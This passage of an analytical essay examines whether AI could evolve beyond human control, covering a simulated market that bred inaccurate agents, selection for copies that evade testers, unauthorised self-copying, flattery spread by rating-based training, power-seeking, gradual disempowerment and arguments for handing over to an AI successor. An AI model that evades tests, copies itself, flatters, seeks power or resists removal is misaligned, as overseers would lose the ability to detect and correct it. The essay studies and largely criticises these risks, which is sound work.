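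Competition might still push developers towards dangerous AI that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators set strict standards. Nuclear power has also become safer, although critics once predicted competition would erode its safety standards. They acknowledge that AI has many more uses than a reactor, and therefore many more ways to fail, and that engineers understand it far less well. But they point out that early farmers bred crops without knowing anything about genes, and had to cope with potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

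The comparison with airlines works best for failures that customers notice. Customers hear about plane crashes, but if a bank uses AI to choose loans, its customers may never find out that the AI chose a bad one. Competition therefore gives the bank much less reason to fix that kind of failure.

### A market that bred bad calculators

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye et al., 2026) describes an experiment on how market rules select AI. Twenty agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. Each problem was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

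Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one. To create the new agent, they had the model write a variation of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them the payment rules.

In one market, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they produced. For comparison, the researchers ran a version without payments in which they replaced two agents at random each round. The table shows averages over ten runs of each version.

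| Rule | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens used, first round | Tokens used, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The changes under random replacement were not statistically significant. They may be chance, or the rewriting itself may tend to produce more detailed prompts.

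In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy collapsed even though nobody rewarded wrong answers. The model is more likely to get a sum right if it writes out its working, but this uses tokens, so prompts that discouraged working saved money and spread. One of them began "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

The experiment supports Boudry and Friederich on one point, since the people who set the payment rule determined the direction of evolution. But it also weakens the reassurance they draw from this, because selection gave even fully domesticated agents a harmful trait that nobody had chosen. Pilgrim and colleagues used a single model and a deliberately simple task in which they expected the two traits to be linked. Such links may be much harder to foresee in real markets. Customers who checked the sums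 would soon have stopped paying for these agents, so the risk is greatest where checking is difficult or nobody does it.

### Why evolvability might matter before AGI

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published "Evolvable AI" in PNAS. Their breeder and ecosystem scenarios closely resemble Boudry and Friederich's domesticated and feral states, but they worry much more that AI will move from the first to the second. They think the point at which AI becomes complex enough to evolve further complexity may matter more than AGI, which they call an arbitrary threshold.

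An organism doesn't need intelligence to do harm. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which has evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that physical robots that evolve could cause significant harm with only animal-level intelligence, especially if large numbers of them cooperated like ants.

The centre also warns that because AI and people share resources, a program that copied itself efficiently enough would eventually take what people need to survive. That doesn't follow from sharing alone, since rats have lived on human food for thousands of years without starving us. The program would also have to spread faster than people could remove it.

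A stronger argument is that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose that, in the earlier example, testers delete half of the copies they catch keeping resources, but one in a hundred of the copies with this trait can go undetected. On average, the detectable copies then leave 0.6 offspring each, the hidden ones 1.2 and the harmless ones 1.0.

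| Generation | Copies with the trait | Share of these that pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | 6% | 91% |
| 20 | 28% | Over 99% |
| 30 | 70% | Over 99% |

The testers would seem to be winning for ten generations, even though the copies they could not detect were already increasing. They could still win by inventing a new test, but only if they realised they needed one. Müller and his co-authors expect AI to be especially good at escaping control, because developers breed it for intelligence.

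### Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a world of self-copying programs like the later Avida. Ray's first program was 80 instructions long. Parasites of only 45 instructions soon evolved. They had lost the code for copying themselves and used their neighbours' code instead. Other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites.

Tierra is good evidence that cheating can evolve without any intelligence or bad intentions once programs copy themselves and nobody chooses which ones survive. It is much weaker evidence that such programs could survive in the outside world. Ray gave his programs a working method of copying and a computer to run on, and they never had to pay for electricity or evade people trying to delete them.

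The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, is much closer to current AI development. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write software. It selects one agent, has the model produce a modified version and tests that version on programming tasks. It can later select and modify successful versions in the same way. Because the agents write code, an improvement may also make them better at improving themselves. Müller and his co-authors think techniques like this are moving AI closer to an ecosystem scenario.

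Boudry disagreed in a letter to PNAS. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of his argument, he points out that an agent's success in the Darwin Gödel Machine depends mainly on two sets of coding tasks that humans chose, and that no agent copies itself in the wild. He borrows a comparison from Claude, which likened the machine to a corn breeder and Tierra to a dish of bacteria exposed to antibiotics.

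Boudry is right that people do the selecting. But the machine already produces its own variants, so people could hand over selection too with a fairly small change. If its designers replaced the coding tasks with a requirement to earn enough money to pay for computing, they would still have chosen the rule but would no longer be choosing the traits, because selection would favour anything that made money, including fraud.

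### Chess programs and many breeders

Boudry uses chess programs to answer the claim that breeding AI for intelligence makes it harder to control. Developers have selected these programs for strength for decades, and the programs now play far better than any grandmaster. Yet they remain tools, and nobody has trouble switching one off. Boudry concludes that a desire to survive or dominate does not automatically come with greater ability; someone has to program it, or it has to evolve through thousands of generations of blind selection.

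This is good evidence that skill alone doesn't produce ambition. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it can influence whether its owner keeps it only by playing well. An AI agent that runs a company's computers might be able to make itself harder to replace. If companies kept such agents longer, the trait could spread even if no agent wanted to survive.

The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Müller and his co-authors note that anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, whose internal settings are public. Even if a company selects for docility, some users will prefer versions that hold people's attention or get past filters. They think this looks more like natural selection in the wild than selective breeding on a farm.

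Boudry replies that crops and dogs have also had thousands of breeders. The breeders' different tastes produced many kinds of dog, so a variety of selectors should make AI less likely to converge on one selfish type. If some people breed harmful AI, he blames their intentions, just as he blames tobacco companies for addictive cigarettes.

His argument is weaker when all the breeders want the same thing. Dog owners disagree about the ideal dog, but nearly every company wants cheaper AI. The market that charged for tokens shows that such a shared preference can make AI less accurate, which would harm customers even if the cause was human greed rather than blind evolution.

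### The July exchange

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), who wrote "Evolvable AI", answered Boudry's letter on 2 July. *Reply to Boudry* argues that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because people can judge a complex AI only by how it behaves, so rare failures can get through. If an AI passes 10,000 tests in a row, its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If it then did a million jobs a day, it could fail 300 of them.

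Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also didn't understand what was going on inside their animals. But a badly bred dog can bite only the people near it, whereas a company can run millions of copies of one AI, which may all have the same flaw.

A second disagreement concerns deception. Müller and colleagues think deception gives AI power over people, whether it evolved or came from training. They think AI could use this power to gain the ability to reproduce with inherited variation. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive. A moth with false eyes on its wings is deceptive in the biological sense because better imitations help moths leave more offspring. But fooling people, he says, doesn't affect whether a language model in use is copied in future. Developers also retrain models that appear to deceive.

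An AI's behaviour may still affect survival at the level of model versions. If people prefer an AI that flatters them, and a company uses their ratings to train its next model, flattery can spread even though no single conversation affects the model's survival. Pilgrim and colleagues mention research in which training for human approval made models flatter people at the expense of accuracy. Boudry would call this breeding, and the company could change its training, but it would first have to notice the problem and be willing to give up the good ratings.

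Müller and colleagues also note that AI systems have already copied themselves without permission. They see this copying as a possible route to an ecosystem scenario, though they don't attribute it to evolution. Because experts consider the collapse of society possible, Müller and colleagues appeal to the *precautionary principle*. In their view, uncertainty doesn't justify delaying affordable measures against serious or irreversible damage.

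Boudry objects that this principle ignores the harm of doing without a technology. For example, opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution because people burned more fossil fuel. But he accepts that the risk of an irreversible catastrophe might justify a stricter rule, and he supports Müller and colleagues' proposed ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

### If AI went feral

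Both sides therefore agree that blind evolution of AI in the wild would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and how bad it would be. Boudry expects some AI to go feral eventually, either by accident or because somebody releases it on purpose. Biology offers some support for this. Breeding can leave domesticated animals and plants less able to survive in nature, but *Getting Back to Nature* stresses that some have gone feral anyway.

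Boudry doesn't think this would be the end of the world. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and the people who fight them, with domesticated AI hunting down feral AI. He points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. In a footnote he admits that humans are an exception, having driven many large animals to extinction. This exception is awkward for his argument because it involves a highly intelligent species competing with less intelligent ones. He answers that feral AI would face domesticated AI as well as people. That defence would work only as long as the domesticated AI was nearly as capable as the feral AI and people could still rely on it.

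AI might also escape human control without returning to blind evolution. Boudry and Friederich think a superintelligent AI would plan its own development, since it would have no reason to leave it to a slow and clumsy process. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) treats such agent-directed evolution as separate from Darwinian evolution. The forum post *evolution is dumb and slow right* replies that even code written by a brilliant AI would be subject to selection, because some code would become more common than other code.

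Foresight would change which variants appeared, but if many AIs had different plans, those whose plans produced more copies that lasted would still become more common. Natural selection would matter much less if a single AI controlled all copying, because it could choose which variants to copy, as a breeder does.

### From scenarios to measurements

Regulators can't enforce a distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios unless they can tell which one a system belongs to. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest asking "Can this system become a lineage?" as well as how capable it is. They propose checking for five properties. The three examples in this debate are checked against them in the table.

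| Property | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine | Market experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system makes copies of itself | Yes | Partly: agents produce new versions when the system selects them | No, the researchers' software replaces agents |
| Something persists from parent to offspring | The program | The agent's code | The system prompt |
| There is a source of variation | Copying errors | A language model rewrites the code | A language model rewrites the prompt |
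| Selection occurs | Competition for memory and processing time | Scores on coding tasks | Profit and bankruptcy |
| The system can act on the outside world | No | No, it runs in a closed test environment | No |

All three have inheritance, variation and selection. None can act on the outside world, but commercial AI agents often can, because they would be much less useful without access to websites and other software. A company might also let an agent start copies of itself for an ordinary reason, such as handling a busy day.

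Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to record how each version descends from earlier ones, including changes to its prompts, memory and tools. They would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require tests of whether agents can still be shut down in unfamiliar conditions. Most of these are yes-or-no rules rather than measured thresholds, so regulators would still have to decide, for instance, how much an agent must pass on to count as having offspring. The rules would also be hard to enforce on someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home.

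## Would humans lose their primacy?

Humans could lose their position even if AI never evolved in the wild, because greater intelligence might be enough to bring power. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error, thinks this is bound to happen. In 2025 he gave a four-step argument in Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton*:

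1. No government or organisation dominates the world, and people do not agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton, who welcomes the prospect, concludes that there will be a succession, either to AI or to people whom AI has made more capable.

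The second and third steps are forecasts about research. The third may not require the second, since engineers have built very capable models without fully understanding how they work. The first step matters because it seems to rule out a joint decision to stop.

The fourth step is the weakest, and Sutton gives no reason for it. Earlier in the interview he defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, a definition he takes from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The other parts matter too, and power also depends on money, allies, legal rights and physical strength. A prisoner may understand the lock perfectly and still be unable to open it. Intelligence does help people get those other things, so the step may be true in the long run, but it needs evidence, which usually comes from the history of our own species.

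### The gorilla comparison

Bostrom compared humans facing superintelligence with gorillas, whose fate now depends on people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019) and says that the gorillas' ancestors gave rise to the human lineage by accident.

The comparison with gorillas shows that a species can lose control of its future to a more intelligent one that isn't hostile to it. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but only a few hundred thousand remain, compared with more than eight billion humans. Loggers and miners who clear a forest usually want timber or metal rather than to harm the gorillas. Even the gorillas' successes depend on people. In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, their number fell to about 250 by 1981 and has since more than doubled, largely because people protect them.

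Individual intelligence doesn't fully explain how humans got into this position. People with brains about as large as ours lived 300,000 years ago, but for most of the time since then they were too few to threaten the gorillas' forests. Human power grew enormously in the last 12,000 years, with farming, writing and industry, although brains did not get larger.

Patel describes an explanation by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Nobody could work out alone how to make bait for an Arctic seal, find the animal and prepare its meat safely. Hunters learn the steps by imitating their elders and occasionally improve one, so knowledge builds up over generations. Larger populations also produce more ideas. Sutton accepts the seal example but calls imitation a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that humans share with other animals. Imitation may be a small part of how one mind works, but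 humans would have had little power over gorillas without it.

A single machine slightly cleverer than a person would therefore not have the advantage over humans that humans have over gorillas. But developers train AI on much of what people have written, so it doesn't have to build a culture from nothing, and they can run a million copies of a good model. Sutton warns that if an AI sent out copies to study different subjects and then absorbed what they had learned, it might also absorb viruses or hidden goals that changed or destroyed it.

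The comparison also fails because gorillas did not design humans. They couldn't choose what early humans wanted, test them for dangerous behaviour or cut off their food. People can do the equivalent with AI, which still depends on them for chips, electricity and repairs. How much this helps depends on whether developers can tell if they have built what they intended. AI will also depend less on people as machines do more of the work.

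### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that fear of a machine takeover rests on a confused idea of intelligence. In a passage from his book *Enlightenment Now* that appears in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, he says people imagine intelligence as an "all-powerful, wish-granting potion" that humans have more of than animals. *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes his complaint that takeover stories project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. In his view, intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else.

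In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that the human wish to dominate grew out of a survival instinct, which AI lacks because it never had to evolve. In Turing Post's summary, they also link the pursuit of dominance more closely to testosterone than to intelligence. According to Belshaw's *AI, domination, and moral character*, LeCun told the Financial Times that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate even in humans, and gave Albert Einstein as an example.

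A wish to rule doesn't follow from being clever, but an AI could seek power as a means to some other goal. An AI told to run a port as cheaply as possible will do better if it controls more of the cranes, has a larger budget and stays switched on, so it has a reason to pursue all three even without a survival instinct. Its designers could set limits on what it may do, but they would have to think of the right ones. If selection among AI systems favours those that are hard to remove, it will also be less reassuring that AI didn't evolve as humans did.

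People can also offer power to someone who doesn't want it. In 1952 the Israeli government offered Einstein the presidency, a largely ceremonial post, and he turned it down. But an AI built to be helpful would probably accept whatever jobs people gave it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could give up power this way until they could no longer command resources or influence what happened. They note that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well at present. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because these systems have always needed people to run them. The second reason is easy to overlook because no economy or state has ever been able to do without people.

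People are both the workers and the customers in the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and pay for labour has made up around 60 percent for more than a century. Companies provide what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did the work, wages would shrink and companies would have less reason to serve people who lived on them.

Companies might have little choice but to hand decisions and jobs to AI. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision could lose customers to a faster rival. It would also have to pay social security contributions for a human employee but not for an AI. Young people might then stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would leave employers even more dependent on AI.

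Culture has also depended on people, because ideas could spread only from one person to another. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and learn from cultural material, so the spread of ideas depends less on people. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an emotional and occasionally hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and the texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar persona in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues say Sydney did little harm, but they see it as an early case of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily.

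States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments have often extended education and political rights because they wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers, and even a dictator has to worry that the police might refuse orders. AI could reduce all these needs at once. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with states funded by oil revenue, which can take less notice of their citizens because they don't depend on them for taxes.

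The three systems could also make one another worse. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying for looser rules and on advertising that makes AI more popular, which brings in more profit. Remedies for one system can move the problem to another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. If it controlled AI-made media to protect the public, it would have more influence over what voters believed.

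People as a whole could lose influence this way even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. So even if Pinker and LeCun are right about AI's goals, humans would not necessarily be safe.

The comparison with oil states is not entirely discouraging, because rights can survive after the economic need for people has gone. Norway found oil in 1969 and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before the money arrived. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. But Norway's police and soldiers are still human, and nobody has tested what happens when a state can replace them with machines too.

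Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in this scenario makes the danger worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička thinks people will react to what they expect AI to do, much as depositors who expect a healthy bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Conflict over AI could therefore change what happens before machines can take over.

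Some opposition has already appeared, even inside the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI have called for a slowdown, and so have executives linked to SpaceX, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), although the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. Resistance may also work better early than late, since a strike would do little to an employer who had already replaced the workers.

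### Trade without control

Economists have a reason to doubt that people would ever have nothing to sell. According to David Ricardo's 1817 theory of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or pack 50 boxes, while a person can write 1 report or pack 5 boxes. To pack one box, the AI gives up 2 reports, but the person gives up a fifth of a report. If they swap one report for one box, the person can pack for an hour and end up with 5 reports instead of 1. The AI gives up 5 reports for 5 boxes, instead of the 10 it would give up to pack them itself.

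The person still has work, but very little economic influence. Suppose there are a thousand such systems for every person, and demand for packers raises the price to 2 reports per box, the most that would be worth paying. The person now earns 10 reports an hour, ten times as much as without trade. But the AI systems produce the equivalent of 100,000 reports an hour, so human labour receives about 0.01 percent of all income. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*, in which people may be rich by today's standards, but almost everything the economy does is for someone or something else.

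Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage either. The AI's time is valuable in this example because the number of AI systems is limited. If a company can run another copy for $1 an hour, packing a box costs it 2 cents, so it won't pay a person who packs five boxes an hour more than 10 cents an hour. Horses could still pull things after the tractor arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 25 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, because their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

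People, unlike horses, can own things. If they owned the AI systems, the other 99.99 percent of income would go to them, and humanity as a whole might keep control. But the owners could be a small group. Sutton points out that most people already have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons, so rule by a few humans through AI would be familiar in that respect. The owners might also find their businesses too fast and complicated to follow, and leave the decisions to the AI.

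Rising wages would not prove that workers were safe. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

### Could countries agree to stay in charge?

Sutton first argues that no organisation speaks for humanity. This is true, but countries sometimes agree on one thing while disagreeing about nearly everything else. The United States and the Soviet Union both helped to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War. They also joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, though the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a huge scale.

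Governments tried several times to coordinate on AI in November 2026. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as the first signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

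The developers who signed promised to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training. That promise can't cover copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. The developers also agreed to support independent testing where appropriate, and they and governments committed to share warnings about serious incidents. Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak.

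Later that month, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they still agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

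On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked all countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries need common methods for evaluating and verifying the risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

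So far, events mostly support Sutton's first step. The two leading AI powers stayed out of the Paris Call, and Guterres was asking for a framework that did not yet exist. But positions can change quickly. Google had not signed in Paris, but it then joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft in endorsing ten principles for responsible development, LaCasse reported on 4 December in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The agreement in Shenzhen also shows that rivals can accept a narrow limit that applies to both.

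It would be hard to check whether either side kept to that limit. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily tell whether an officer has thought about a target or just approved what the software suggested. Computer chips are easier to track than software. The United States already restricts which chips China can buy, though to stay ahead, not as part of a joint limit.

These agreements also deal mainly with dangerous models, accidents and weapons. A company that replaced its whole staff with safe, well-tested AI would not break any of the promises made in Paris. To prevent gradual disempowerment, governments would first have to notice it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring things such as AI's share of the economy and of major company decisions. They also say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

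### Which kind of primacy could last?

Humans would first stop being the most capable beings on Earth, which is what a crossover means. This change has already begun in mathematics, and only halting AI development or making people far more capable could stop it.

Next, humans would probably stop being the main source of change, as AI took over more research, investment and design. This could take much longer than the crossover, because people would still have to build factories and get used to new products. Humans could also choose to keep some of this role, for instance if they still preferred music made by other people.

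Humans could keep control of AI even after it surpasses their intelligence. A landowner can employ a manager who knows far more about farming, and can still dismiss the manager. But the landowner needs a legal right to the land, a way to notice bad management, and a farm that can survive the change of manager. Similarly, people would need to keep their votes and property, have trustworthy ways to check AI's work, and be able to run hospitals and power grids if they switched a system off. Competing countries and companies would also need to accept similar limits, or those that kept people in charge might fall behind.

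Formal human control would be poor evidence that these conditions still held. The kings of the Franks kept the crown for decades while officials known as mayors of the palace ran the kingdom, until one of the mayors, Pepin, took the crown in 751.

Moral importance doesn't depend on ability, so humans could keep theirs however capable machines became. If machines turned out to have feelings or interests that mattered more, humans would no longer matter most, but a person's pain would matter no less than it does now. The greater danger is that whoever was in control might not care about human interests. People who had lost control would depend on the goodwill of those who had it, as the gorillas in the Virunga mountains already depend on humans.

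## Should humans welcome a successor?

Butler's Cellarius wanted people to destroy every machine before the machines took over. Some technologists now hold nearly the opposite view, that handing over to AI would be good, or at least no great loss. They need a moral argument for this as well as a forecast, because people can expect something to happen and still wish it wouldn't.

### Who wants a successor?

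In September 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. Its subject was the "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that guests came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape US policy on AI. One guest, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to be a tool. Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said it would be okay if humans didn't survive. He reasoned that AI has learned from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

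People can attend a meeting without agreeing with its organiser, as Carson showed, and one researcher doesn't speak for a company. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports that Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thinks few people hold such beliefs but that those few have great influence. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Lanier had also been hearing at AI conferences that having children makes people too committed to the human species.

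Google co-founder Larry Page is probably the best-known supporter. In 2015 he accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk didn't want digital minds to take over. In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. He wrote that it has no particular allegiance to biology. The writer Jasmine Sun finds such views troubling. In Qureshi's summary, she argues that it is hard to advance safety policy when prominent people can't even agree that humans should stay in control.

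Musk has moved some way towards Page. On 3 August 2014 he posted, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was increasingly probable. A boot loader, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* explains, is a small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed. In April 2025 he repeated the remark without the word "hope". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) reports that by October 2026 he had recast what he once hoped to avoid as a possible success, in which humanity spreads superintelligence beyond Earth. This doesn't make him a successionist, because he still voices concern about AI safety, and people could live on at home while machines travel to the stars.

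### The next stage of the universe

In *The future of AI*, a February lecture, Sutton (2026) calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and says people should therefore embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". *AI fear exaggerated* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) reports that he gave much the same advice in Shanghai the previous September, and that he also said some people and organisations stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it.

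Sutton explained the idea more fully to Patel. In his history of the universe, dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, can produce an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. Life is now producing designed things, including machines that may be able to design. Once designers understand intelligence, they can change it in ways and at speeds that reproduction doesn't allow. Sutton counts design as one of the universe's four great stages and thinks people should be proud of starting it.

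By Sutton's own description, the new stage has hardly begun. Engineers train a large neural network rather than design it piece by piece, and they understand only parts of how it works. In that respect, it seems more like a child than his account suggests.

The larger problem is inferring what is good from what happens. The biologist T. H. Huxley, Julian's grandfather, attacked this inference in *Evolution and Ethics*, a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1893. He pointed out that the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist does. Evolution might explain how people came to have both kind and cruel impulses, but it gave no reason to prefer the kind ones. He concluded that moral progress depends on fighting the cosmic process rather than imitating it.

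The philosopher G. E. Moore made a related argument in *Principia Ethica* (1903), partly against Herbert Spencer, who tended to treat "more evolved" as though it meant "better". Moore argued that if the two phrases meant the same thing, asking whether more evolved behaviour is better would be as pointless as asking whether bachelors are unmarried, yet people can sensibly ask it. Philosophers have since found a weakness in this test, because people could also sensibly ask whether water was H<sub>2</sub>O before chemists discovered this. Moore may therefore not have proved that goodness differs from being evolved, but anyone who thinks they are the same still has to give a reason, as the chemists did.

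Sutton's argument needs the extra premise that later stages of the universe are better than earlier ones. This is hard to believe in general, because the later stages include the Sun swelling in several billion years and probably destroying the Earth.

Sutton has other reasons, which are at least judgements about value. He regards understanding the mind as a goal people have pursued for thousands of years. In a lecture in Singapore he called the creation of superintelligent agents an "unalloyed good", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). He also told Patel that the world is in a pretty bad state, which makes him more open to change. Patel replied that even a Russian fed up with the tsar would have been wise to ask what change a revolution would bring before supporting it. Sutton accepts that a succession could turn out well or badly. If so, whether to welcome it depends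 on what the successors would be like rather than on their place in the history of the universe.

He also said in Singapore that many calls for AI safety are really calls for centralised control, which he thinks authorities would abuse. He prefers decentralised cooperation, in which people and AIs with different goals trade and work together. The worry about abuse is reasonable, but the alternative may depend on a rough balance of power. Two shopkeepers cooperate partly because neither can simply take the other's shop, and a court would step in if one tried. An AI far more capable than everyone else might not need to cooperate.

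### Minds of greater worth

Faggella's case for a successor rests on consciousness. According to Vox, he suggested in a New York talk that the ability to have experiences and to matter morally may be the rarest and most valuable thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He asked why people shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further, with kinds of bliss and value that people can't imagine.

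Some familiar moral theories seem to support him. Many people think a human life matters more than a mouse's because humans have richer pleasures and pains. *Superhuman Moral Standing* points out that a machine capable of far more happiness than any person might then deserve much greater weight. The same goes for theories that base moral standing on the ability to reason, since a machine might reason far better than people.

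But people don't apply these theories to one another in this way. A cheerful person doesn't count for more than a depressed one, and a professor's vote is worth the same as a labourer's. Perhaps everyone above a certain threshold has equal moral standing, in which case superhuman minds would matter only as much as humans. Even if they did matter more, it wouldn't follow that humans should make way for them, just as a surgeon who saves hundreds of lives has no right to move into a patient's house.

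Nobody knows whether such machines would be conscious. Scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness, and asking the machine doesn't help much. A language model learns from text written by people who have feelings, so it could describe pain convincingly whether or not it felt any. If people handed the planet to machines that felt nothing, Faggella's flame would go out, and there might be no conscious beings left.

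The British astronomer Martin Rees seems to make his support depend on whether the successors are conscious. In *Martin Rees*, an episode of his podcast, Faggella gives Rees's view the title "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". According to the episode's summary, Rees sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and minds that build their own successors, and thinks wasting the chance of a far more diverse future would be more tragic than losing our species.

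Requiring a successor to be conscious is sensible but not enough. Cows are almost certainly conscious, which is a good reason to treat them well, but hardly anyone thinks it is a reason to put them in charge. A conscious machine might still be cruel, or care only about winning at chess. Before stepping aside, people would need to know what the machines valued as well as whether they felt anything.

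*The human biological advantage over AI* argues that machines could never qualify as successors, even if they became conscious. It claims that only beings with a central nervous system can feel pain and love in their bodies, and so only they can understand what their actions do to others. It compares AI to a human psychopath who imitates empathy, but psychopaths have central nervous systems, so the comparison weakens the argument. A body may help people care about others, but it clearly isn't enough. The paper also asserts that nobody could ever manufacture or simulate a nervous system, which is a strong claim about all future engineering.

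Supporters of a successor can reply that ignorance about whether AIs are conscious could also lead people to mistreat enormous numbers of minds by treating them as tools. This serious worry supports research into machine consciousness, and perhaps some legal protection for AIs in case they can suffer, but neither requires humans to give up control.

### Are AIs our children?

Moravec called the machines humanity's children, and Sutton uses the same comparison to argue against controlling them. In an interview for the Wall Street Journal, he asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

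Most parents would not want lasting control over their children. But they do control them for years, and afterwards the police and the courts have some control too. A grown child also has only about the strength of one person. If children could make a million copies of themselves overnight, parents might want to discuss stronger controls.

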